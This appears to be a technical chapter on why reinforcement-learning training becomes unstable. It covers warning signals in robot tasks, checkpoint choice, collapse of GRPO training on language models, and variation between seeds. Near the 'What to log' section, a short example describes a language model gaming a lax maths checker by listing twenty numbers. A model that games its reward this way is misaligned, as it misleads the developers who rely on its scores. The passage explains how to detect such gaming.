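**Exploding value estimates** are a sign of the divergence described in the theory of the deadly triad. A developer can often work out limits on the true values in advance. For the walking robot, they must lie between −100 and 100, so a critic that predicts 5,000 is wrong, whatever the robot's current score.

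The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector. A spike in the norm means that the next update may move the weights a long way. Spikes can occur when the value errors grow or a batch contains unusual data. Clipping the gradient limits the damage but doesn't fix the cause.

Loss of rank is a drop in the effective rank of the features in the network's last hidden layer. The effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which these features vary across a batch of states. If all 512 features in a layer rise and fall together, the effective rank is 1, and the layer can distinguish states only along a single line. Inactive units, also called dormant units, output values close to zero for nearly every state. With ReLU activation, a unit that is inactive for every input receives no gradient and may never recover. Researchers treat both signs as evidence of plasticity loss,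 a decline in the network's ability to learn from new data.

**Large policy changes** are a warning sign because they could overwrite good behaviour. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the old and new policies give the same probabilities to all actions and grows as they move apart. Limiting how far the parameters move does not necessarily limit the KL divergence. *Zero Collapse* (2026), a paper on the policy-gradient failure of the same name, notes that its own rule bounds the change in the parameters, but the resulting change in the actions depends on how those parameters define the policy. Suppose a policy draws a torque from a bell curve and an update shifts the average torque by 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.02 if the curve's standard deviation is 0.5, but 2 if the standard deviation is 0.05.

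### How one update can ruin a policy

Even a small update can sharply change the return. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) found that popular algorithms for continuous control pass through regions where a single update leads to a wide range of returns. A policy that controls a robot can have a good return before the update, but that return does not show how many of the possible next updates would make the robot fall.

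Two other papers from that year found similar sensitivity. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) studied imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. From one update to the next, the reward could change by more than half of its maximum while the training loss changed by less than 1% of its range, so the loss curve was almost useless for spotting bad policies. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) gave a theoretical explanation for this behavior in some tasks. In chaotic systems, tiny differences in the policy grow over an episode, and the return can become such a jagged function of the policy's parameters that no direction of improvement exists.

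Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, measured the effect directly. They took a trained policy, drew many small batches of data, applied one update from each batch to a separate copy of the policy, and measured the return of every copy. For PPO, averaged over ten seeds, the standard deviation of these returns was about 106 on the simulated robot Ant, 234 on Hopper, 265 on HalfCheetah and 799 on Walker2D. (The tasks have different scales, so these figures don't rank them by difficulty.)

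The same paper also tests whether PPO's critic can reveal this spread without the extra test episodes. The correlation between the critic's values and the actual returns after an update was 0.74 on HalfCheetah, about 0.5 on Ant and Hopper, and only 0.20 on Walker2D. Critic values that show no sign of instability are therefore weak evidence that the next update is safe.

The developer can also use the same test to filter updates, rejecting those that give too many low returns. In Jabs and colleagues' comparison, this method reduced the spread on Walker2D from 799 to 643 but increased it on HalfCheetah from 265 to 370. Their own method, which penalizes extreme values in a critic that predicts a whole distribution of returns, cut the spread on Walker2D to 196 but raised it on HalfCheetah to 413. The filter also needs a lot of computation, because it has to evaluate many possible policies for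 every update.

The measured robustness of a policy depends on what counts as a failure. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) perturbed 64 copies of policies that had solved a task, and recorded the perturbation size at which a given share of the copies failed. Policies trained with evolution strategies, which search by trying random changes to the weights, tolerated perturbations 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as those trained with PPO did, depending on the threshold for failure.

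### Which signals come before the failure

A useful warning has to appear early and distinguish runs that will fail from those that won't. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested several warning signals in 612 training runs on five simulated robots. Most runs used SAC with very wide networks (2,048 units per layer), no normalisation, and several gradient updates per environment step. The researchers chose this setup because it fails often. An automatic guard stopped a run when the critic's loss passed 100 million, its average value estimate passed one million, or either stopped being a finite number.

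With four updates per step, the guard stopped 31 of 64 identically configured runs on Walker2d and 11 of 32 on Ant within 80,000 steps. Bu and colleagues then examined which signals at step 15,000 could have distinguished the failing runs from the surviving ones. They measured this by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing run shows a stronger signal than a randomly chosen surviving one, where 0.5 is chance. They also calculated how many training steps a developer would save by stopping runs based on each signal, counting every wrongly stopped run as a full loss.

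| Signal at step 15,000 | AUC, Walker2d | AUC, Ant | Steps saved, Walker2d | Steps saved, Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of value estimates | 0.78 | 0.98 | 444,000 | 247,000 |
| Fall in rank since learning began | 0.79 | 0.94 | 438,000 | 151,000 |
| Share of inactive units | 0.38 | 0.37 | −261,000 | −80,000 |

Growth in the value estimates gave advance warning of failure, but the warning was far from perfect. At step 15,000, the estimates in the failing Walker2d runs still had to grow by a median factor of 122 to trigger the guard. The rule correctly stopped 22 Walker2d runs, wrongly stopped 6 and missed 9, saving about 10% of the total training steps.

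On Walker2d, falling rank predicted the failures about as well as growth in the value estimates did, but it mostly appeared alongside that growth and gave no earlier warning. In 24 failing runs that Bu and colleagues logged more closely, the value estimates left their normal range a median of about 6,300 steps before the guard acted. The rank left its normal range in only 14 of those runs, a median of 500 steps after the value estimates did.

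Inactive units predicted instability no better than chance. On HalfCheetah with 16 updates per step, more than three quarters of the critic's units were inactive, yet the score kept rising and the guard never intervened. Resetting the critic at intervals raised the score further, so the inactive units may still have lowered the score.

These results concern failures of the critic rather than drops in return. No Ant run at this setting reached a positive return, so there was no good performance to lose. One HalfCheetah run, continued to 200,000 steps, ended below half its best return without triggering the guard. The forecasts also didn't transfer to TD3, another actor-critic method, where they were indistinguishable from chance.

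Layer normalisation prevented the failures. In 32 pairs of Walker2d runs with matching seeds, the guard stopped 17 of the runs without normalisation and none of the runs with it. But among the pairs in which the guard stopped neither run, the median return was 85 with normalisation and 252 without, so a developer who watched only the value estimates would prefer the version that performed worse.

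Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar trade-off when they trained DQNs of different widths to balance a pole on a cart. They compared three ways of scaling the network with its width:

- Mean-field scaling, in which the hidden features change substantially during learning, gave the highest peak return, 79.6. At large widths the values diverged and the features lost rank.
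- Lazy scaling, in which the features barely move from their starting point, reached 72.1, but the computation was numerically ill-conditioned, so small errors could have large effects.
- Maximal update parametrisation, which aims to keep the size of feature changes similar at every width, prevented divergence and loss of rank at all the settings they tried. It reached only 49.7.

An episode of this task can last 500 steps, with a reward of 1 per step, so none of the three came close to solving it. The study shows that scaling affects stability in a small problem, but not whether the stable version would also lag in a network that had learned the task.

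There is less evidence that the gradient norm and the policy change provide early warning. In language-model training, *What Broke & Why* (2026) claims that these and two other signals give 30 to 100 steps' warning before the reward breaks. A developer who wanted to stop runs when these signals crossed a threshold would also have to know how often healthy runs cross it. Echevarrieta and colleagues still list finding reliable indicators of degradation in training data as future work.

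### Disturbing a run on purpose

A developer can test a training run's stability through perturbation auditing, which means deliberately disturbing the run partway through and recording whether it recovers. Zhang and colleagues built StabilityBench to do this. Its disturbances include multiplying the learning rate by ten for ten steps, adding random noise to the network's weights, adding noise to the robot's observations or actions, and corrupting the rewards. Each run otherwise continues as usual, for one to three million steps in the control tasks.

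On HalfCheetah, the brief jump in the learning rate made PPO collapse permanently, while SAC and TD3 continued to learn. All three had similar scores before the jump, so comparing those scores would not have revealed the difference. PPO may have failed to recover because it learns only from fresh data, which comes from a robot that moves badly once the policy is damaged. SAC and TD3 can still learn from experience they stored before the jump.

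SAC and TD3 tolerated shifts in the data better than PPO but were more sensitive to corrupted rewards, so they aren't more stable in general. Runs often recovered from disturbances in the first 10 to 30% of training, but disturbances in the last third frequently caused permanent collapse. An audit's results therefore apply only to the disturbances, timing and settings that the developer tested.

To look for warning signs, Zhang and colleagues also trained a separate model on undisturbed runs to summarize gradients, losses and other measurements. This summary drifted away from normal before the score collapsed. They describe the result as retrospective because they picked out the runs that collapsed and examined the period just before, so it doesn't show that the drift can forecast a collapse. The drift also followed a disturbance they had introduced, and the agreement between gradients from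 different batches dropped immediately after that disturbance. The model may therefore not detect a collapse that starts without one.

### Choosing a checkpoint

A developer can avoid many of these problems by saving checkpoints and keeping the best one. Stable Baselines3 returns the last policy by default, while Sample Factory and RL Games can return the policy with the highest average reward over recent training episodes. A more careful method is to test checkpoints on separate validation episodes.

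Echevarrieta and colleagues compared the three methods in their PPO runs. They used five validation episodes per test and limited validation to about 20% of the resources used for learning. Excluding ties, the validated policy beat the last policy in 66% of comparisons when degradation was low, 95% when it was moderate, and all of them when it was high. Choosing a policy by its returns in the training data helped much less, partly because those returns tend to overestimate how well the updated policy performs. The last policy was often adequate, though. In 20 of the 21 combinations of task and training phase, its return was typically more than three quarters of the way from the worst return so far to the best.

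Choosing the best checkpoint hides the instability of the run. The best score so far can never fall, so in the ten-score example it goes 10, 30, 50, 70, 90, 90, 90, 95, 95 and 96. A robot whose score swung between 20 and 96 throughout training would also end with a best score of 96. This instability matters if the developers resume training from the chosen checkpoint, because the next few updates could undo what the robot has learned.

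Choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation score also biases that score upward. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and each reaches the mark in 90% of episodes and falls in the rest, for a true score of 80. With five validation episodes, each checkpoint has a 59% chance of scoring 100, and the chance that at least one of the ten does so is over 99.9%. The chosen checkpoint's validation score would therefore almost certainly be 20 points above its true score.

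Using more validation episodes reduces this bias, and testing the chosen policy on fresh episodes removes it. With 500 fresh episodes, the standard error of the robot's score would be about 2.7, small enough to distinguish 80 from 100. These episodes don't measure how stable the training run was, so the developer should also report the last checkpoint's score and the worst drawdown (96 and −50 in the ten-score example).

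## Why reinforcement learning on language models collapses

Developers often use reinforcement learning as the last stage of training a language model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model answers questions, such as maths problems, and a program checks the answers and rewards the correct ones. The model is the policy, the text so far is its observation, and each action is a token (a word or part of a word) drawn at random according to the model's probabilities.

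Reinforcement-learning runs on language models often improve for a few hundred steps and then collapse. Most have no critic, so developers can't watch for the exploding value estimates that gave advance warning in the robot experiments. Between December 2025 and June 2026, five papers each proposed a different cause.

### One step of GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for this training. It keeps PPO's clipped objective but drops the critic, and compares each answer with other answers to the same question. A training step goes as follows:

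1. The model writes a group of answers to each question. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, used 128 questions per step and 16 answers to each.
2. A checker scores each answer, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.
3. The software turns each score R into an advantage, A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each failed one −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If all eight answers have the same score, the model learns nothing from the question.
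4. For each token, the software computes the ratio r of its new probability to its old one, and adjusts the weights to increase the average of min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A). With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a correct answer brings no further gain once r passes 1.2. Lowering it in a failed answer brings none once r is below 0.8.

Developers often split a batch of answers across several updates, so later updates train on answers from a slightly outdated policy. Clipping limits the effect of this drift. GRPO learns from complete, scored answers and doesn't bootstrap, so the deadly triad can't explain its collapses.

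### Same weights, different probabilities

Developers usually generate answers with one program (the sampler), such as vLLM, and update the weights with another (the trainer), such as FSDP or Megatron. They copy the new weights to the sampler after each step, so the two programs should give every token the same probability. But the probabilities differ slightly because computers round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. The two programs add in different orders, and a single program may change its order when the batch size changes.

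*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B, an open model, was solving a competition problem. After the words "The problem states", the sampler's most likely next token was "that", but the trainer's was a colon followed by line breaks. Rounding can have an even larger effect in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, because a small difference can change which ones process the token.

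This difference is the training-inference mismatch. For a single token, it is

δ = log(probability in the trainer) − log(probability in the sampler)

The mismatch between the sampler's and the trainer's versions of the policy makes training off-policy even when developers update only once per batch, because the sampler generates the answers and the trainer computes the gradient.

Small differences can compound over a long answer. If the ratio between the two probabilities is 1.001 at every token, the ratio for the whole answer is about 2.7 after 1,000 tokens and about 150 after 5,000. This assumes that all the errors are in the same direction. If each ratio were equally likely to be 1.001 or 1/1.001, the product over 5,000 tokens would typically stay within about 7% of 1.

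The sampler's and trainer's probabilities can also differ far more at a few tokens than at the rest. In *LongCat-Next*, the Meituan LongCat Team (2026) found tokens with a probability above 0.4 in the sampler and as low as 0.01 in the trainer, while the other tokens in the same answers differed by about 0.001 on average. A ratio of 40 at one token has the same effect on the product of the ratios as a ratio of 1.001 at about 3,700 tokens. Such a token can also affect the rest of the answer, because the sampler generates every later token conditioned on it.

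### Training without mismatch

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* tests whether mismatch alone can cause a collapse. It introduces VeXact, a sampler that matches the trainer's probabilities bit for bit by sharing the trainer's model code and fixing the order of additions.

The simplest comparison uses REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, with one update per batch and no clipping. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, a run that used vLLM as the sampler began to decline after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The run that used VeXact kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534. The comparison includes only one run per sampler.

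The GRPO comparison used Qwen3-1.7B, a dense model (one without separate experts). With VeXact, the training reward stayed at about 0.93. With vLLM, the result depended on which program supplied the old probability in the ratio r:

- When the trainer recomputed it, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665.
- When the sampler supplied it, the reward fell to about 0.4 but not to zero.

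VeXact also remained stable with two further seeds.

Recomputing the old probability leaves the sampler's probabilities out of the update. Using the sampler's probability fixes this, but the gradient still comes from the trainer's arithmetic, so an update that makes a token more likely in the trainer may make it less likely in the sampler. In the first ten steps of training on school maths problems, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction given their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

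### Why the mismatch grows

Rounding explains why the two programs disagree, but not why the disagreement grows during training. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 maths problems. Its accuracy collapsed at around step 300, just as the mismatch rose sharply. The gradient norm also rose. Since the useful part of the gradient should shrink as a model fits its data, they concluded that noise was coming to dominate the gradient. When they cut the learning rate to a tenth, the mismatch stayed low. They therefore see mismatch as partly a product of optimization, and hypothesize that noisy updates move the weights into regions where the same rounding errors have larger effects.

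Longer answers may add to the problem. In these runs, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error in the gradient is at most CT², where T is the length of the answer and C depends on the largest mismatch at a single token. Tripling the length therefore multiplies this bound by nine, though the actual error may grow much less.

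Dong and colleagues propose a more specific mechanism, which they call objective-level hacking. Let X be a token's contribution to the GRPO objective, and ρ its probability in the trainer divided by its probability in the sampler. Mismatch adds an unintended term to the objective, approximately

ΔJ = Σ Cov(X, 1/ρ)

where the sum runs over all tokens. Training can then increase the objective by strengthening this covariance, without producing more correct answers. In reward hacking, by contrast, the model exploits a flaw in the checker.

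To test the idea, they deliberately distorted the objective. They started from GSPO, a variant that clips whole answers instead of single tokens, because the mismatch in Qwen3-30B-A3B did not grow abnormally with it. They then multiplied the weight of every token with a probability below 0.1 by 1.2, 2 or 3. The mismatch grew each time, fastest with the largest multiplier, and performance fell and did not recover. Reducing the weights of these tokens also made the mismatch grow, but multiplying each token's weight by an independent random number with mean 1 did not, which suggests that bias matters more than noise.

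Clipping single tokens distorts the objective in a similar way, because it removes some tokens from the update. In the same model, tighter clipping made the mismatch grow faster. The effect was much weaker in a dense model with 7 billion weights, where the mismatch grew by 2%, compared with 88% in the mixture-of-experts model over the same period.

### Failed answers and unlikely tokens

Two other explanations concern the updates themselves, and would apply even if both programs gave identical probabilities.

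Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, studied models that answer questions using a search engine. They found that correct answers often became less likely during training while the reward was still rising. They call this lazy likelihood displacement and attribute it to failed answers that resemble correct ones.

For example, suppose one of the two correct answers in the group of eight begins with the same search query as four failed ones, which found the right page but misread it. The query's tokens get +1.73 from the correct answer and −0.58 from each of the four failed ones, for a total of about −0.58. The update therefore makes a good query less likely.

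By step 140, about 60% of the failed answers began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct answer's search. To measure the effect of single updates, Deng and colleagues sampled 50 training questions, left out those whose answers were all correct or all wrong, and applied one GRPO update for each remaining question to a fresh copy of the model. Late in training, the update made the correct answers less likely for more than half of these questions. Failed answers also produce larger gradients as they become less likely, and these gradients lower the likelihoods further, until the gradients explode.

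*A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) examines how an update changes the probabilities of all possible next tokens. It counts the sampled token as likely if its probability is above C = Σp², the sum of their squared probabilities. If there are four possible tokens, with probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, C is 0.42, so only the first counts as likely.

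Suppose the sampler picks a token that has probability 0.1, and the answer is correct. A small update to the model's output scores raises the probabilities of that token and the other two unlikely tokens, and lowers the probability of the token whose probability was 0.6. The probabilities become more even, so their entropy (a measure of how spread out they are) increases.

YSS and colleagues trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on maths problems and used only one kind of token at a time:

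| Tokens used in the update | Typical effect on entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Likely tokens in correct answers | Falls | Stable, but soon stops improving |
| Unlikely tokens in correct answers | Rises | Collapses into random text |
| Likely tokens in failed answers | Rises | Collapses into random text |
| Unlikely tokens in failed answers | Falls | Improves at first, then becomes repetitive and collapses |

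Training on all the tokens from correct answers and none from failed ones was more stable, and performed about as well as DAPO, a refined version of GRPO.

### Which explanations are compatible

The accounts based on mismatch can describe stages of one process. Rounding creates a small difference between the programs, the difference biases the objective, and the bias pushes training towards weights where rounding matters more. In longer answers, the errors build up over more tokens.

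The main disagreement is about noise. Zhang and colleagues emphasize noise in the gradient, but random noise in the token weights had no such effect in Dong and colleagues' experiment. These are different kinds of noise, so a direct test would add random noise to the gradients of a healthy run and check whether the mismatch grows.

The experiment with a lower learning rate doesn't distinguish between the explanations, because smaller updates would slow down any of these processes. If everything took ten times as long, the collapse at step 300 would come at about step 3,000. Zhang and colleagues reply that the slower run also followed a different course, surging at around step 1,500, whereas the faster run rose evenly until it collapsed. This is weak evidence because it comes from single runs.

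The VeXact results count against the strongest versions of the other two explanations, because those GRPO runs also penalized failed answers and updated unlikely tokens, yet stayed stable. Such updates don't always cause a collapse, at least in a small model that solves maths problems. Search tasks may be different, because answers often share a first query and the model must continue from text it didn't write. Deng and colleagues point out that PPO is fairly stable on these tasks, which mismatch alone doesn't explain.

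Two experiments with VeXact would help to settle the matter:

- Researchers could repeat the search training with VeXact as the sampler. A collapse would show that likelihood displacement is enough by itself. If training stayed stable, mismatch would be a necessary part of the failure.
- They could also repeat Dong and colleagues' experiment with distorted token weights. VeXact keeps the mismatch at zero, so if performance still fell, the distorted objective would be doing the damage directly, and the growing mismatch in ordinary runs would be partly a symptom.

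### How the remedies work

Matching the two programs removes the mismatch but slows computation, because a fixed order of additions rules out some optimizations. A faster option is to store numbers in the FP16 format instead of BF16. FP16 keeps three more binary digits, so its rounding errors are about eight times smaller for numbers within its range. Zhang and colleagues still saw a similar collapse with FP16.

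Importance correction reweights the data without removing the mismatch. It multiplies the gradient from each answer by the answer's probability in the trainer divided by its probability in the sampler. This is correct on average, but the weights vary widely. If the log-ratios of single tokens are independent with a standard deviation of 0.02, close to the mismatch Dong and colleagues measured, the log-ratio of a 5,000-token answer has a standard deviation of 1.4. An answer one standard deviation above the average in log-ratio then gets about 17 times the weight of an answer one standard deviation below it, so a few answers dominate the update.

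Developers reduce this variation by correcting each token separately and by either capping large weights (truncation) or dropping the tokens or answers that have them (masking). Each change brings back some bias. Correcting single tokens also does little about the text that follows a token whose probability differs greatly between the sampler and the trainer. For example, a token with probability 0.4 in the sampler and 0.01 in the trainer gets a weight of 0.025, but the tokens after it may keep weights near 1. This could be why truncation and masking only delayed the rise in entropy by a few steps in *LongCat-Next*.

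**Filtering** removes suspect data. A filter based on the average log-ratio of an answer can miss a single bad token, because a ratio of 40 at one token shifts the average over 5,000 tokens by only 0.0007. The LongCat team therefore set a limit on the difference between the two probabilities at each token. In the VeXact experiments, the best filter added up the mismatch over the whole answer and rejected answers whose total exceeded a threshold. With this filter and truncation combined, training closely followed the run without mismatch. Filtering also throws away useful data, and a limit on a total may reject long answers more often than short ones.

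Lowering the learning rate works because halving it roughly halves the expected gain from an update but cuts the harm from noise to a quarter. Zhang and colleagues halve the rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. They set the interval to 1.8 times the number of training steps before answer length surges. That factor comes from only two models of the same family, and they chose it after comparing several intervals. The surge also happened in the runs that their schedule kept stable, so developers can use it to decide when to lower the rate but not to predict whether a run will fail.

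Other remedies change which tokens an update can make less likely. Deng and colleagues add a penalty when an update makes part of a correct answer less likely. Winner Advantage Policy Optimization (WAPO), from YSS and colleagues, ignores answers that score at or below the group's average. In tests of up to 600 steps on three model families, WAPO was generally more stable than GRPO, DAPO and GSPO.

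The published results on when collapse begins are:

| Remedy | Model and task | Without the remedy | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeXact with REINFORCE | Qwen3-30B-A3B, maths | Decline after step 280 | No decline |
| VeXact with GRPO | Qwen3-1.7B, maths | Decline within 650 steps | No decline |
| Truncation by token | Qwen3-4B-Base, maths | About step 300 | No collapse |
| Masking by token | Qwen3-4B-Base, maths | About step 300 | Still collapses |
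| Halving the learning rate every 125 or 204 steps | Qwen3-4B-Base, maths | About step 300 | No collapse |
| Halving the learning rate every 250 steps | Qwen3-4B-Base, maths | About step 300 | Later collapse |
| Likelihood penalty, strength 0.01 | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, search | About step 200 | About step 220 |
| Likelihood penalty, strength 0.2 | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, search | About step 200 | No collapse by step 500 |

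The GRPO comparison with VeXact used three seeds, but the test of filters in the same paper used one. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated seeds, and Dong and colleagues' main results don't include repeats either. Deng and colleagues tested four models once each. All four collapsed within 300 steps without the penalty and remained stable with it, which is better evidence than a single pair of runs. About half of the Walker2d runs described earlier survived without any remedy, so a useless remedy tested once would have appeared to work about half the time.

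### What to log

Most of these failures leave traces before the reward reaches zero. A team should record at least the following:

- The largest mismatch at any token in each batch, as well as the average. In one GRPO run on Qwen3-1.7B, the average was small, but the largest values of δ were close to 1, a ratio of about 2.7.
- The KL divergence between the new policy and the sampler's probabilities. When the trainer recomputed the old probabilities in the VeXact comparison, the usual KL estimates stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling.
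- The entropy of the token probabilities, because a rise can precede random text and a fall can precede repetition.
- The probability of correct answers to a fixed set of questions, before and after updates.
- The gradient norm, the average length of answers, and the share of tokens clipped and answers rejected, with separate figures for correct and failed answers.
- The versions of both programs, the number format and the type of processor, since each can change the mismatch.
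- The score on held-out questions, together with a sample of complete answers.

A run can look healthy on all numerical measures and still produce a model that exploits its reward. For example, if a maths checker accepts any answer that contains the right number, the model may learn to list twenty numbers. The reward rises smoothly, and the score on held-out questions rises too if the same checker marks them. Removing the mismatch or stabilizing the updates would only make the model learn this exploit more reliably. To detect it, the team has to read some of the highest-scoring answers or mark them with a checker that it didn't use in training.

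## How much results vary between identical runs

In 2018, Peter Henderson and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in performance between two groups of training runs that used the same program and differed only in their random seeds. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone, 2018) calls this perhaps the most shocking result in Henderson's paper. Such a difference could lead a researcher to publish a useless change to the program as an improvement.

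A year later, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) showed in *Let's Play Again* that the scores of a single trained policy can also vary widely from game to game. They trained three algorithms with ten seeds on each of five Atari games, then had every policy play 100 games. For PPO on Breakout, the scores of individual games covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level, even though the mean score of 209.3 had a standard error of only 3.2. If that standard error comes from all 1,000 games, the standard deviation of their scores is about 100.

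On Q*bert, a single policy trained with the A2C algorithm tended to score either high or low each time it played, and scores near the overall mean were among the rarest. On Space Invaders, the scores formed two clusters only when the ten policies were pooled, so the difference was between training runs. Researchers who play only a few games with each policy can mistake variation within a policy for variation between runs, or the reverse.

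### Where the variation comes from

Nagarajan and colleagues list five sources of randomness in a typical training run:

- the network's initial weights
- exploration, meaning the random actions that the agent tries
- randomness in the environment
- data order, meaning which stored experiences go into each update
- the graphics processor (GPU), which may add numbers in a different order each time and so round them differently

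A physical robot adds sources of variation that no seed controls, such as sensor delays. *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) remarks that many researchers neither control these sources nor report how they handled them.

To isolate each source of randomness, Nagarajan and colleagues gave each random process its own seed and switched the GPU to a deterministic mode, in which the same calculation always gives the same result. Five runs of DQN on Breakout then ended with identical weights. They then let one source vary at a time, with five runs for each. After 20 million steps, they tested every policy on 100 fixed episodes.

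| Source allowed to vary | Mean final score | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 146.7 | 0 | 0% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 44% |
| Environment | 29.0 | 10.9 | 38% |
| Exploration | 126.9 | 21.4 | 17% |
| GPU arithmetic | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12% |
| Data order | 132.8 | 8.9 | 7% |

(The environment runs used a harder version of the game, which repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, so their low mean isn't comparable with the others.)

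In the GPU experiment, small rounding differences were enough to separate the runs. The runs had identical experiences for tens of thousands of steps, until these differences grew large enough to change an action. The agents then saw different data and learned different things from it. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a cascading effect.

The order of the sources in the table is much less certain. With five runs and normally distributed scores, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation is about 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured value. The spread from initial weights differed from the spread from GPU arithmetic only at a lenient 10% significance level, and did not differ significantly from the spread from exploration. Data order had the smallest standard deviation for final scores but the largest when each run was scored by its best checkpoint, because one run had a checkpoint that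 scored over 200.

The percentages also can't be read as shares of a total. If rounding errors are enough to start a cascade, removing any one of the other sources still leaves many that can start one.

Fixing every seed helps a developer find bugs by making a run exactly repeatable, but only under the same conditions. The same deterministic program gave a different learning curve on a machine with a different GPU, operating system and library versions. A fixed seed also selects just one of the many results the algorithm could have given, without reducing how much they vary from seed to seed.

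### Testing the measures on invented results

The standard error of 3.2 on Breakout measures the uncertainty in the mean score, not how much the scores differ, and it would shrink with more games.

Measures of spread don't shrink in this way, but each can hide failures. Suppose a team trains 100 policies on a task scored from 0 to 1,000. Successful runs score 850 and failed runs score 0.

| Failed runs | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard error | IQR | 5th-to-95th percentile range | CVaR, worst 4% |
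|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 595 | 390 | 39 | 850 | 850 | 0 |
| 20 | 680 | 340 | 34 | 0 | 850 | 0 |
| 4 | 816 | 167 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 30 failures, no run scores near the mean of 595. A band of one standard error around the mean, from 556 to 634, contains no runs. A band of one standard deviation, from about 205 to 985, contains every successful run and no failures.

With 20 failures, the 25th and 75th percentiles are both 850, so the IQR is 0. With 4 failures, the 5th and 95th percentiles are also both 850, so the range between them is 0 too. The CVaR of the worst 4% reflects the failures in every row, but it is the same for 4 failures as for 30, so a team that reports it should also report how many runs failed.

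Some researchers report the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results. With 20 failures it is 850, the same as if every run had succeeded. Patterson and colleagues consider it most useful for averaging over many tasks, where a few trivial or impossible ones would otherwise distort the result. They warn that it can hide real faults when used on a single task. In nearly every environment they tried, DQN failed rarely but catastrophically. In a simulated moon landing, some agents flew off into space, and in a task with a cliff, a few learned to jump off it immediately.

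### Variation between policies and within one policy

Chan and colleagues measure variation between runs in two ways. Dispersion across runs is the interquartile range of the runs' scores at the same point in training. They smooth each learning curve first, because otherwise ten runs that all average 70 but swing between 50 and 90 at different times would seem to differ. Risk across runs is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the runs' final scores, which is the average score of the worst runs.

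For a fixed policy, they instead compute both measures over repeated episodes. They divide the training measures by the range from the starting score to the 95th percentile, and the fixed-policy measures by the median score.

The walking robot shows why a developer needs both kinds of measure. Suppose every policy from algorithm A reaches the mark in 90% of episodes and falls in the rest, while algorithm B produces nine policies that always reach the mark and a tenth that always falls. Both algorithms have an average return of 80. For A, the CVaR of the worst 10% is 80 across runs but −100 across episodes of any one policy. For B, it is −100 across runs, but nine of the policies never fall. The developer could test B's policies and discard the bad one, but would find the same fault in all of A's.

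Two other methods show more of the distribution than a single range does. One is the tolerance interval, a range that should contain a proportion β of all the runs an algorithm could produce, with an error rate of α. Patterson and colleagues explain that a researcher computes the range between two percentiles, then widens it to allow for the limited number of runs. For 100 runs, with β = 0.9 and α = 0.05, a standard calculation that makes no assumption about the distribution's shape gives an interval from the second-worst run to the second-best. In the example with four failures, the interval would be 0 to 850, which includes the failures.

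A performance profile plots, for every possible score, the share of runs that exceed it. If 30 of 100 runs failed with scores near 0 and the other 70 scored about 850, the curve would stay at 70% from just above 0 to about 850, then drop to zero. The curve shows the full distribution of scores, but each combination of algorithm and task needs its own, so a large comparison can produce over a hundred curves.

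### One hundred runs on each of 59 tasks

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a single number that is easy to interpret. They propose the min-max normalised interpercentile range (IPR):

IPR-X = 100% × [P(50 + X/2) − P(50 − X/2)] / (M − m)

Here P(q) is the qth percentile of the runs' scores on a task, X is the percentage of runs to cover in the middle of the distribution, and M and m are the highest and lowest possible scores. Where they couldn't derive those limits, they used the highest and lowest returns in their experiments. They recommend X = 90, which gives the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. In the invented example with 30 failures, IPR-90 is 85%.

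Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge that the choice of 90% has no theoretical basis. The choice matters when the failure rate is close to the cutoff. Patterson and colleagues found that DQN failed in about 5% of runs on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task. At that rate, roughly half of all 100-run experiments would, by chance, have too few failures for IPR-90 to detect.

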